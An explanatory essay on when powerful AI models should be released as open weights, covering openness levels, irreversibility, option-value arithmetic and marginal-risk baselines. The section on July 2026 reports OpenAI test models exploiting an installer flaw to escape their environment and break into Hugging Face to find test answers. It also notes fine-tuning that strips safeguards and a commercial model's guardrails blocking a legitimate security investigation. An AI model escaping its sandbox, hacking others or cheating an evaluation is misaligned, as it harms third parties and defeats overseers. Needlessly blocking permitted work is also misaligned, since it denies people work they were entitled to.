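# When powerful AI models should be opened to the public before AGI, and who should decide

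## What it means to open a model, and what has to be decided

An AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an answer. Its developer designs a network of simple calculations and runs huge amounts of text, images or other data through it, while a training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs become useful. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

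Opening a model means publishing its weights for anyone to download. Anyone with enough computing power can run the model without the developer's knowledge, change it and pass it on. A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls, and outsiders can use it only as a service, if at all. Developers face this choice with every model they finish. The choice matters more as models approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work, though definitions differ.

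Weights matter so much because they are the expensive part of a model. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey with more than 100 expert contributors (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Altering a finished model costs far less. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training the finished weights a little further on new examples. A law firm can use it to adapt a model to legal drafting, and speakers of a minority language can use it to improve the model's command of their language. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon, but this behavior is stored in the weights, so further training on examples of compliance can undo it.

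### From fully closed to fully open

Developers routinely use several arrangements between keeping a model secret and making it fully public. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of openness, adapting earlier work by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University. Two of the levels involve an API (application programming interface), through which a customer's software sends requests to a model on the developer's computers. The table below follows their scale, but the examples in its bottom row come from a presentation by OSPO Alliance (2025), a group that supports open-source offices in companies and public bodies.

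| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application, such as a chatbot | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
| Access through an API | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Adapt the model to their needs without holding the weights | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
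| Open-weight | Download the weights and run the model on their own computers | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Download all of these and use them within the limits of a licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | Download all of these and use, change and share them without restriction | OLMo, Pythia |

People often call everything in the top four rows closed. The large step is from fine-tuning through an API to open weights. Until the weights are open, every request passes through machines the developer controls, so the developer can log it, block it or cut off the customer. After that, the developer can rely only on the licence, which is unlikely to stop someone planning a crime.

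Developers can also choose who gets access and in what order. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) defines structured access as giving chosen outsiders a limited kind of access for a specific purpose. For example, Anthropic has kept Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, out of general release but lets selected organisations use it for defensive security work (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). In a staged release, the developer limits access at first, watches what happens, and then lets in a larger group. The developer may publish the weights as the last stage or stop before then.

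### Why most "open-source" models are only open-weight

Journalists, companies and politicians often call any downloadable model "open source". The term has a stricter meaning in software, where it requires a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the code for nearly any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard software definition, extended this meaning to AI in version 1.0 of its *Open Source AI Definition* in 2024. Under that definition, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes.

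The weights alone do not give people all of that, because they do not show how the developer produced them. The definition therefore also requires the complete source code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data that a skilled person could build "a substantially equivalent system". It does not require the data itself. If a developer cannot lawfully share some of the data, it can instead provide a full description of that data's origin, selection and processing, and a list of whatever others can download or buy. The definition does not prescribe a particular licence for the weights since, as InfoQ (2024) pointed out, the copyright questions remain unsettled.

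Meta's Llama models do not meet the definition of open-source AI, because their licence restricts what users may do and Meta publishes the code for running them but not the code for training them. OSPO Alliance also lists Mixtral and Granite as non-compliant. It counts BLOOM as open-source AI, but the table above places BLOOM second from the bottom because its licence limits use. On a strict reading, Bengio and colleagues have the stronger case, since the definition requires freedom to use the system for any purpose.

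The term "open-source" matters where a law gives models with that label special treatment, and Bateman and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act uses parts of the software definition but omits or contradicts others. The term matters much less to the question of danger. The argument over release is mostly about weights, because anyone who has them has the finished model and can strip out its safeguards without the original training data. If a developer published the data and code but kept the weights, everyone else would still have to pay for the training. Researchers have found that people of varying expertise can adapt open models for harmful uses in biology and hacking on a limited computing budget, according to The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026).

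### What openness offers, and what the developer gives up

Open weights let researchers anywhere test a developer's claims, look for flaws and check whether a model complies with a standard, without having to trust the company or country that made it. This is useful between rivals such as the United States and China. But nobody can yet analyse a model's weights as fully as a programmer can analyse ordinary software, by reading the source code and working out what it will do. More people looking makes it more likely that someone finds a fault, as Bengio and colleagues say, but does not guarantee it.

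Open models also help research and adaptation, because a university or small company that could never afford to train a leading model can build on someone else's. Users can run the model on their own machines, without sending patient records or company secrets to another firm's servers. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, lists control over running costs among the attractions for businesses. Chinese models have won American business customers largely on price, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, and start-ups value having an alternative to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two American companies that dominate the market for closed models.

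How many people benefit from an open model depends on more than whether they can download it. Stored at one byte each, the weights of Kimi K3 would fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than the memory of any personal computer, so most of its users have to rent machines or go through a company that does. Bateman and colleagues argue that technical training and language also limit who benefits, since an open-weight model with poor documentation and little ability outside English does not do much for most of the world.

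They also observe that closed models can provide some of what people want from openness. A non-profit organisation could run a closed model under transparent rules and offer it free, with support, in poor countries. Vetted researchers could study a closed model under structured access. But customers need the weights if they want to be independent of the developer and keep using a model after its maker raises the price, changes the terms or goes out of business.

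In return for these benefits, the developer gives up control of the model. A company that runs a closed model can watch for signs of misuse and close the accounts responsible. If it discovers a flaw, it can fix the model for every user at once, or withdraw the model if the flaw is bad enough. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it, and other companies may have built the faulty one into their products by then. Sites that host models, such as Hugging Face, can delete the files. This hinders casual wrongdoers, but determined people will find a copy that someone else has saved.

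A company that keeps its model closed may have the power to stop misuse but use that power badly. In 2024 Bateman and colleagues found little public information on how many developers of closed models monitor how their models are used, or how well they do it. A developer can still improve poor monitoring of a closed model later, but it cannot regain control over published weights. Bateman and colleagues also judged that publication tends to increase both the good and the harm a model can do, though not always equally. Whether publication does more good than harm therefore depends on the model.

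### From two camps to four questions

In 2023 and early 2024, the debate over open models at times became a conflict between two camps. Supporters saw open models as a way to speed up innovation and keep a handful of companies from owning the technology. Opponents feared that criminals and hostile states would use the models where nobody could monitor them, and that humans might eventually lose control of AI.

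In April 2024, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, invited people from both sides of the debate to a meeting in Bellagio, Italy. The meeting led to *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, whose eighteen authors included employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Hugging Face as well as academics and campaigners. They agreed that open models were a positive and lasting part of the field, and that a small number of models, most of them still to come, might be dangerous enough to justify "precautionary friction", such as staged release and structured access. They thought the remaining dispute was over how to draw lines in specific cases, and they listed seventeen questions they could not settle.

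Agreement of this kind was fairly easy to reach in 2024. The Bellagio group tentatively judged that there was no compelling evidence that any major company had opened a model it clearly should have kept closed, so nobody had to concede much about a model that already existed. The debate has since become somewhat more heated again. In 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, urged the US government in a letter to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. Anthropic declined to sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that such models could help people develop biological weapons. The Straits Times notes that both men have money at stake, since Nvidia sells more chips when more firms run their own models, and Anthropic makes its money by selling access to closed ones. Amodei's warning concerned "sufficiently capable" systems, so he and Huang disagree about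 where to draw the line and how soon, which is the kind of disagreement the Bellagio group expected.

People in such exchanges often confuse four questions. One is whether a given model should be open at all. The answer depends on what the model can do and what its release would add to the tools people already have, so general arguments for or against openness don't settle it.

The timing of release also has to be decided. Delaying release needs a different justification from refusing it, namely that something useful will happen during the wait. For example, Ding and Anderson report that before the Chinese developer Z.AI opened its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it carried out security reviews and warned some of the organisations at risk about weaknesses in their systems.

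People who agree on both of those points may still disagree about the evidence. Tests of the original model give a poor idea of what it could do after hostile fine-tuning, so Bengio and colleagues want developers of open-weight models to test for that as well. Someone also has to decide whether, when tests are inconclusive, the developer must show that the model is safe or critics must show that it is dangerous. No experiment can settle that question. Bateman and colleagues call release decisions value judgements, shaped by how much risk and uncertainty the people deciding will accept, so two people can read the same results correctly and reach opposite conclusions.

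That makes it important who decides. Up to 2024, the deciders were mostly a few for-profit companies, which weighed the matter largely in private. Someone can agree with a company's decision to open a model and still object that the company should not have made it alone. Bateman and colleagues asked that whoever decides do so consistently, weigh society's interests as well as their own, and explain their reasons in public, but they did not say who that should be. The choice of decider also affects the answers to the other questions, since a body that cannot test models itself has to take the developer's word for what they can do.

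All four questions have become pressing in late 2026 because open-weight models now trail the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day, by a few months, according to The Wire China. Within a day of its release, Kimi K3 replaced Anthropic's best model at the top of a prominent coding leaderboard, although it trailed the leading Western models by a wide margin on cybersecurity tests, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Washington supports American open models but is considering measures against Chinese ones, and Beijing has proposed export controls that could cover the weights of China's largest models, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

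## Irreversibility and the value of waiting

A developer that has finished a model can open it now, or keep it closed and decide later. It can go back on only one of these choices. Many people conclude that developers of powerful models should wait, and their argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can recall weights that a developer has published.
2. A developer can open a closed model later, but it cannot close an open one.
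3. People learn more about a model's dangers as time passes.
4. The more capable a model is, the more harm it can do.

If all four hold, the case for waiting grows stronger as models become more capable.

Few people on either side of the debate dispute that published weights cannot be recalled. According to The Next Web, Dario Amodei of Anthropic has consistently argued that developers lose control of a frontier model once they publish its weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, describes many benefits of openness and also calls the release of weights irreversible.

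Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make this argument forcefully in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which treats advanced AI as a security problem comparable to nuclear and biological weapons. They liken the weights of a model that could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction to a recipe for a bioweapon, because either is "irreversibly proliferated" once it is public. They think publishing such weights may be a far greater threat than losing them to a rival superpower's spy, because terrorists could download the published weights and are far more likely than a superpower to make bioweapons. They suggest that states agree to prohibit the release of models above certain levels of ability, such as that of an expert virologist, citing the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent.

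Hendrycks and colleagues propose a ban rather than a delay. Someone who is sure that a model has expert-level virology skills and is too dangerous to make public gains nothing by waiting to decide. The argument for waiting applies to models that may or may not be dangerous, and it depends on whether the developer will know more later.

### What OpenAI could still do in July 2026

An incident in July 2026 illustrates what a developer can do while it still controls its model. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with their usual refusals reduced. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found an unknown flaw in the software they were supposed to use to install packages, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open models, to look for the test answers.

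One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated it, encrypted it and cut off its own researchers' access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI said it used the time to make its research environments more secure and extend its monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the largest planned training runs stayed on hold after that, and that OpenAI restarted one of them on 28 August.

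If OpenAI had published the prototype's weights in June, it could still have paused training its next model, but it could not have deactivated the copies on other people's machines or known how many there were.

The incident only partly supports the case for closed models. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*). Hugging Face's security team had already stopped the intrusion by the time the two companies were in touch. OpenAI's control over the model did not prevent the attack, but it meant the company could stop that model from carrying out another one.

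### Option value

Economists worked out the logic of such choices about land development half a century ago. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered when to develop a natural area if development is permanent and its consequences are uncertain. Claude Henry published related work the same year.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that its owner could clear for farming. The owner knows what the farmland would earn but not what the forest is worth, which depends on whether it contains valuable genetic material. An ordinary study would compare the average returns from clearing and preserving, and recommend the higher. It would leave out the option of preserving the forest for now, finding out what it is worth, and then choosing.

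In the OECD's example, an owner who waits to learn whether a forest is valuable can then choose to preserve it or clear it. Preserving it yields 320 if it is valuable and 60 if it is ordinary, while clearing it yields 140 either way. Waiting therefore lets the owner preserve a valuable forest and clear an ordinary one. An owner who has promised to preserve the forest forever gets only 60 if it is ordinary, and one who has already cleared it can no longer get the 320 if it is valuable.

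Economists use the term quasi-option value, or more loosely option value, for the gain from learning more before choosing. Even someone who doesn't mind risk and cares only about average results should want it. It exists only when the outcome is uncertain, one of the choices is irreversible, and the person deciding will learn something while waiting.

Option value is easy to overstate. It cannot be negative, because information that might change a decision never makes the average result worse, but it can be smaller than the losses from delay. The economist A. M. Freeman had concluded that it could be negative, and Fisher and Hanemann (1985) replied in *Quasi-Option Value* that he had confused it with the overall advantage of preservation. Arrow and Fisher had themselves said that an irreversible step may be right. In their view, irreversibility reduces the step's benefits, which are then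 weighed against its costs in the usual way.

### A worked example

Opening a model resembles clearing the forest. Suppose an open model brings benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. There is a 15% chance that it is dangerous, in which case it also does damage worth 50 in each period. After the first period, everyone knows whether it is dangerous. The numbers are invented and could be in any unit, such as billions of dollars.

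Opening the model without knowing whether it is safe is worth 10 − (0.15 × 50) = 2.5 per period on average. If the developer knows by the second period whether the model is safe, and opens it only if it is, that period is worth 0.85 × 10 = 8.5 on average.

| What the developer does | Period one | Period two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the model now, for good | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Waits, learns the truth, opens only a safe model | 0 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
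| Waits, learns nothing, opens the model anyway | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Opens the model now and withdraws it if it proves dangerous | 2.5 | 8.5 | 11 |

A developer that compares opening the model now with never opening it will open it, because opening has an expected value of 5 and never opening has a value of 0. Waiting would have had an expected value of 8.5. It gives up the first period's average value of 2.5, but avoids a 15% chance of a second period in which the damage exceeds the benefit by 40, which is worth 0.15 × 40 = 6. Fisher and Hanemann would call the 6 quasi-option value, while the OECD would use the term for the 3.5 that remains after subtracting the 2.5 lost by waiting.

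The last row gives the value of a release that the developer could take back, which is impossible with published weights. That value, 11, is higher than the value of waiting, so in this example a developer that could undo the release should release the model at once, despite the 15% chance of danger. The developer has a reason to wait only because it cannot undo the release.

While it waits to open a model, a developer can get some of that 11 by offering the model as a service during the first period. Customers get part of the benefit, and the developer can still shut the service down. But shutting it down can only limit harm that is slow enough to interrupt. If a dangerous model did damage worth more than about 67 in the first period alone, release would lose value on average in that period, and the developer should wait even if it could withdraw the model afterwards. OpenAI noticed the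 July attack six days after it ended, which suggests that some of the harm from AI agents will be too fast to interrupt.

The same calculation gives the highest risk a developer should accept. Call the benefit per period *b*, the damage per period *c* and the chance of danger *p*. Opening now is worth 2(*b* − *pc*), and waiting is worth (1 − *p*)*b* if the developer will learn whether the model is dangerous and *c* is larger than *b*. Opening now is better when *p* is below *b*/(2*c* − *b*), which is 10/90, or about 11%. A developer that ignored the option to wait would accept any chance of danger below *b*/*c*, or 20%. Between 11% and 20%, the developer should wait even though opening now would do more good than harm on average.

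Nobody knows the true value of *p* for a real model. The OECD's chapter notes that delay may still help in such cases, by revealing something about the probabilities. It also describes a study of Costa Rica's tropical forests by Bulte and others, who found that uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation, but that this mattered considerably less than valuing the forests properly. The same may well be true of AI models. If a developer has badly misjudged the benefit or the damage, a careful treatment of option value won't correct the error. Comparing opening now with waiting already accounts for irreversibility, so a further penalty would count it twice.

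### Capability raises the benefits too

The case for waiting gets stronger only if harm grows faster than benefit, or if danger becomes more likely. The claim that more capable models can do more harm is plausible, but is not quite enough to support the conclusion. If the damage in the example doubles to 100 and the benefit stays at 10, the chance of danger that a developer should accept falls from 11% to about 5%. If the benefit doubles too, the acceptable chance stays at 11%.

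Biology gives the best reason to think that harm will grow faster. According to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defences would take years to build even in the best case. A model that helps drug companies slightly more would not obviously make up for that.

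The case for waiting is less clear for hacking, because the ability that lets an attacker find a hole in a system also lets its owner find and close it. Supporters of open models say that broad access helps defenders more. Amodei thinks the opposite is likely, though his example is again biology. But he also wrote for Anthropic that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". So a model's general capability is a poor guide to how long its developer should wait. A small improvement in virology may add much more to the case for delay than a large one in translation or bookkeeping.

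### How permanent the harm is

Released weights stay public forever, but they may become less dangerous over time. A model that can break into today's software may have few targets in three years, after companies have fixed the flaws it can exploit. The OECD similarly argues that changes to land can be irreversible to different degrees, since even a cleared forest may grow back as a secondary forest.

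In the example, if the damage in the second period falls from 50 to less than about 27 while the benefit stays the same, opening now is better. However, old models also become less useful. If benefit and damage both halve in the second period, waiting is still better, but only by 4.25 to 3.75.

This is more reassuring for some dangers than for others. Software companies can send out a fix in days or weeks, but instructions for making a virus more contagious do not go out of date in the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that people could exploit a public bioweapon recipe "indefinitely". Even a brief danger may do permanent harm, since later defences could not undo the deaths from a pandemic in the first year after release.

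People who doubt that the harm is permanent also point to the cost of hardware. Even compressed, Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. Few criminals own a machine that can run it, and a cloud company running it for them could in principle notice what they are doing.

This protection is real but likely to weaken. Computing power tends to get cheaper, so more people will be able to run K3 each year, and Moonshot cannot withdraw the weights it has released. Well-funded groups can already buy or rent the necessary hardware. Publication also lets other organisations supply computing capacity that a model's developer lacks, as it did for K3. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling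 the model because it had run out of capacity.

### Whether waiting teaches anything

A developer that waits and learns nothing ends up with 2.5, the worst result in the table, because it has given up a period of benefits and then taken the same gamble. Waiting is worthwhile only if the developer is fairly likely to learn the truth. If the chance of learning it is *q*, waiting is worth 2.5 + 6*q*, which is more than 5 only if *q* is above about 42%.

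Waiting does not produce knowledge by itself because, as Fisher and Hanemann point out, information usually costs money and has to be sought. In 2025, OpenAI postponed an open-weight model for the second time in four weeks. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*, it wanted to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas of the model's behaviour, because it could not retract the weights after release. A developer that can describe its tests in this way has a much stronger case for waiting than one that only says it is being careful.

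The most serious objection to waiting is that some lessons come only from release. Internal testers cannot think of everything that millions of users will try. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning, and they accept that it somewhat strengthens the case for going ahead. In their example, someone has to drill to find out whether there is enough oil under the seabed.

They thought that most environmental harm was different, because biologists can study a plant's medicinal properties without anyone clearing the forest around it. People can also learn much of what they need to know about a model's dangers without releasing it. Testers can fine-tune a private copy to remove its safeguards, then see whether it helps a novice with a virus or breaks into a practice network. In July 2026, OpenAI learned that models whose weights it had not published could break out of a closed test environment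 and into another company's systems. The benefits are harder to study in private, since nobody can list in advance what thousands of companies will build with a model.

The amount a developer must release to learn something also matters. An oil company can drill one exploratory well before committing to a whole field. A developer can similarly give a few users structured access and then let in more. It can't run such a trial by publishing a few of the weights, because they would be useless on their own, and once it has published all of them, there is no trial stage left.

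Publishing the weights is also a poor way to learn about misuse. WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, reported that it is hard to get a full picture of how people use open-weight models. Developers of closed models, by contrast, know from their own usage data that people are already trying to use those models for cyber and biological attacks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*.

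Whatever a developer learns from publishing a model comes too late for that model, but it can help with the next one. This is a good argument for opening weaker models first, rather than the strongest, and watching what people do with them, as far as anyone can, before deciding about stronger ones.

### What a developer gives up by waiting

So far the example has assumed that waiting loses only the benefits of the first period, but withholding a model can also close off choices permanently. Customers may come to depend on a few suppliers they cannot easily leave, and those suppliers may gain power that later governments cannot undo. The companies that signed the July letter supporting open models warned of a few "single points of failure" and weaker competition, as quoted in GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026).

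Hugging Face ran into the problem of depending on a supplier while investigating the July attack. It first turned to a leading commercial model, but the model's safety guardrails blocked the work, so it used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from China, according to The Indian Express. The company did not need anyone's permission to use GLM 5.2. Kapoor and colleagues list developers' inability to withdraw access as one of the features that make open models beneficial. This inability makes a mistaken release permanent, but it also protects users from losing the model if the supplier changes its mind or a government forces it to withdraw access.

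The OECD's chapter describes the same difficulty in climate policy. Governments may be unable to recover money spent on cutting emissions, but they also can't reverse the warming that happens while they wait to see whether the spending is needed. The remedy is to count both losses. In the example, waiting is still the better choice if the permanent harm it causes is valued at less than 3.5.

A developer that holds back one model for a few months is unlikely to do much permanent harm, because would-be users can turn to other open models, as Hugging Face did. If every leading developer kept its best models closed for ten years, the harm could be much greater. The objection is therefore weak against a short delay for a particular purpose but strong against an indefinite one.

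An indefinite delay may also become permanent. A developer can technically open a closed model later, but a company that earns billions from selling access has a strong reason never to release the weights. The weights may also get out without the developer's consent. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that employees who believe in unrestricted access might leak them, and they think that security good enough to keep out the most capable states is implausible. Setting a date to reconsider the decision would help counter the commercial incentive, and better security would help prevent leaks and theft, at least by anyone other than those states.

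### If a rival publishes first

While a developer waits, someone else may publish an equally capable model. After the July attack, OpenAI said that "many external models, including open source ones, will soon reach comparable capabilities", according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. The lag of a few months behind the frontier also holds for cybersecurity, according to UK AI Security Institute findings reported by The Decoder. If a rival's model is certain to appear and would do the same damage, waiting protects nobody once that model is out, though how much harm the developer's own release would add depends on what is already available.

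A delay of a few months can still be worthwhile if somebody uses it to fix vulnerable systems. A rival's release is also rarely certain. The rival may be late, its model may be weaker in the area that matters, or it may decide to wait too. If developers each assume that the others will publish, they can all end up publishing because of that assumption.

In the example, suppose a rival has a chance *r* of opening an equal model at the start of the second period. Waiting prevents the second-period damage only if the developer learns the truth and no rival opens a model first, so the value of waiting becomes 2.5 + 6*q*(1 − *r*). Waiting is better than opening now only if the product of those two chances is more than about 42%. If a developer puts both chances at 70%, the product is 49% and it should wait. If it puts both at 60%, the product is 36% and it should open the model now.

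The case for waiting therefore depends most on the premise that people learn more about a model's dangers over time. Published weights almost certainly can't be recalled, but that alone is no reason to release a model next year rather than today. The developer must also have a good chance of learning something that would change its decision while the decision still makes a difference.

Learning matters less when the possible damage is very large. If a dangerous model would do damage worth 100 per period, opening it loses 5 per period on average, and the developer should keep it closed even if it expects to learn nothing. Further tests could change that decision only by showing that the model is safe enough to open. The expert virologist AI that Hendrycks and colleagues describe falls into this group. Most of the models that developers now argue about probably do not, so a developer that wants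 to wait before opening one of them should be able to say what it expects to learn and by when.

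## Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the difference between the risk with the release and the risk without it. A developer therefore has to estimate both the damage its model might do and how much of that damage would happen anyway. Publishing a model may change little if criminals can already download an equally capable one, but otherwise it may give them abilities they could not get elsewhere.

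Kapoor and colleagues set out the idea of marginal risk for open models in February 2024, while a US government agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, was preparing a report on the subject. They define it as the amount by which open models increase the danger of intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. The definition excludes accidents. It also excludes events like the July attack on Hugging Face, because nobody asked the models to break in.

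### The six steps

Their method adapts threat modelling, which security engineers use to work out who might attack a system and how. An analyst starts by naming the threat, including how someone would carry it out and with what resources, since a lone hacker works differently from a government agency. The analyst then describes how much of this misuse already happens without open models, and which defences, such as spam filters or criminal law, already limit it. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, either by giving attackers something new or by defeating those defences. Finally, the analyst considers how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions behind the conclusion.

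Kapoor and colleagues assessed two cases and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had been making such images with Photoshop for years, and a Telegram bot had used cruder AI to produce more than 100,000. But anyone with some skill could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and once they shared the tuned model, people with no skill could use it. There were already real victims. Defence looked difficult because many of these models run on a phone or laptop, although websites could still remove the images and the models tailored to produce them.

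Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for this, and defenders used similar ones. They knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using an open model for such searches. They showed a piece of faulty code to ChatGPT, which is closed, and to Llama 2, which is open, and both spotted the flaw. A company running a closed model would also struggle to block such requests, because most people who look for flaws want to fix them.

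Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that these steps are not a rule for deciding whether to release a model. The steps leave out the benefits of opening a model and the drawbacks of keeping it closed, and they cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

### What earlier studies had left out

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Hazell's 2023 study of personalised email scams did not examine whether the emails would get past the filters in email services and operating systems. Musser's 2023 study of disinformation worked out how much cheaper propaganda would be to write, but not what it would cost to distribute, which is probably the larger expense. An incomplete study may still be right about the danger, and Kapoor and colleagues claimed only that these studies, on their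 own, did not show that open models had increased it.

Omitting the baseline had the largest consequences in biology. In 2023 Gopal and colleagues at MIT examined what a malicious user could learn from an open model about obtaining viruses capable of causing a pandemic. They concluded that society had to stop model weights from spreading, but they had not compared the model with the internet. OpenAI and RAND, an American research organisation, later made that comparison. According to Kapoor and colleagues, neither found that people with a language model did significantly better at finding the information than people with only the internet.

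Those results describe the models of the time, and Kapoor and colleagues warned that low marginal risk then did not prove the risk would stay low. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those tests did not establish that the models would provide such help, but the results are much less reassuring than the earlier comparisons with the internet.

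The earlier estimate of the hacking risk is also no longer reliable. It assumed that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. Since then, according to Bengio and colleagues, AI agents have found previously unknown software flaws, and AI companies have reported that criminals and groups linked to governments use AI in real attacks. This evidence does not provide a new estimate, because it does not show how much more AI would help attackers if the weights were public.

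Few researchers have measured that difference. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes the additional risk from open-weight models over closed ones as unclear, citing a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) find in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with what is already available.

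### Why it matters whether a model is the first of its kind

An attacker who wants help with a virus needs only one model that can give it. Once such a model is public, a second one of equal ability adds little for that attacker, unless it is cheaper to run or easier to modify. Judging by marginal risk therefore favours opening a model that is no more capable than those people can already download. It is a strong reason against opening a model that exceeds every open one in a dangerous skill, because attackers could otherwise get that help only through a company able to refuse them.

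Tse and colleagues turn this into three levels of testing. Open models that exceed the best closed ones would get the most intensive testing, with outside audits. Models that match the closed frontier would get standardised tests, and those well below it would get only a simplified evaluation. Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models and co-wrote the framework, benefits from light treatment of models below the frontier. The levels are still sensible, as long as developers apply them to each dangerous skill separately. Kimi K3, for example, ranks much higher in coding than in cybersecurity.

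The benefits of releasing a model should be measured against the same baseline as the risks. If a model adds no danger because people can already get the same thing elsewhere, it may also add little good. Its developer can still point to a lower price, better performance in a neglected language or a less restrictive licence, but cannot credit a near-copy with all the benefits of open AI.

OpenAI considered marginal risk before it opened its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the company gave the comparison with existing technology more weight than in earlier releases because it could not intervene meaningfully afterwards. To estimate the worst case, they fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with three Chinese open-weight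 models and o3, a closed OpenAI model.

In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the rest. It was generally the most capable of the open models, but often only slightly. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the model posed a "minimal marginal risk" over existing open models.

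OpenAI had not fine-tuned the Chinese models in the same way, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could get from them and overestimated the gap. That error makes its conclusion safer. OpenAI had also already judged o3 to be below its own threshold for high risk in both fields, which gave it a second argument that did not depend on other developers having published something similar.

### Three baselines

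The same model's marginal risk can be large or negligible, depending on the baseline it is compared with. The main candidates are the best open model, the best closed model and a world without modern AI.

The best existing open model is the natural baseline for deciding whether to publish a new model's weights. Attackers can already use the existing model without restrictions, so any capability the new one adds would be new to them. For a fair comparison, the developer has to test both models after similar fine-tuning.

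The best closed model is a harder baseline to interpret, because attackers can use it only as far as its safeguards and monitoring let them. Kapoor and colleagues rightly insist that nobody should assume these protections work. To address this, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, as an upper limit on what an attacker could get from o3 by tricking it. Ordinary customers did not have that version, so if o3's safeguards stop some attackers, the comparison understates how much an open release would help them. Anthropic's Mythos Preview is an extreme case, since only selected organisations can use it. An open model with equal hacking ability would not exceed the best existing capability, but it would give most criminals a capability they do not have.

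One possible baseline is a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023. This baseline stays fixed when a competitor releases a model. Comparing against it shows how much risk AI has added in total, but not how much a particular release adds.

In 2025, in at least one area, it made little difference whether a new open model was compared with the best open model or the best closed one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and that the leading Chinese open models did about as well. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Gpt-oss therefore added almost nothing to what other models already offered, but compared with a world without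 AI, it gave anyone with the right hardware close to an expert's score on that test. However, Wallace and colleagues found that models still fell far short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

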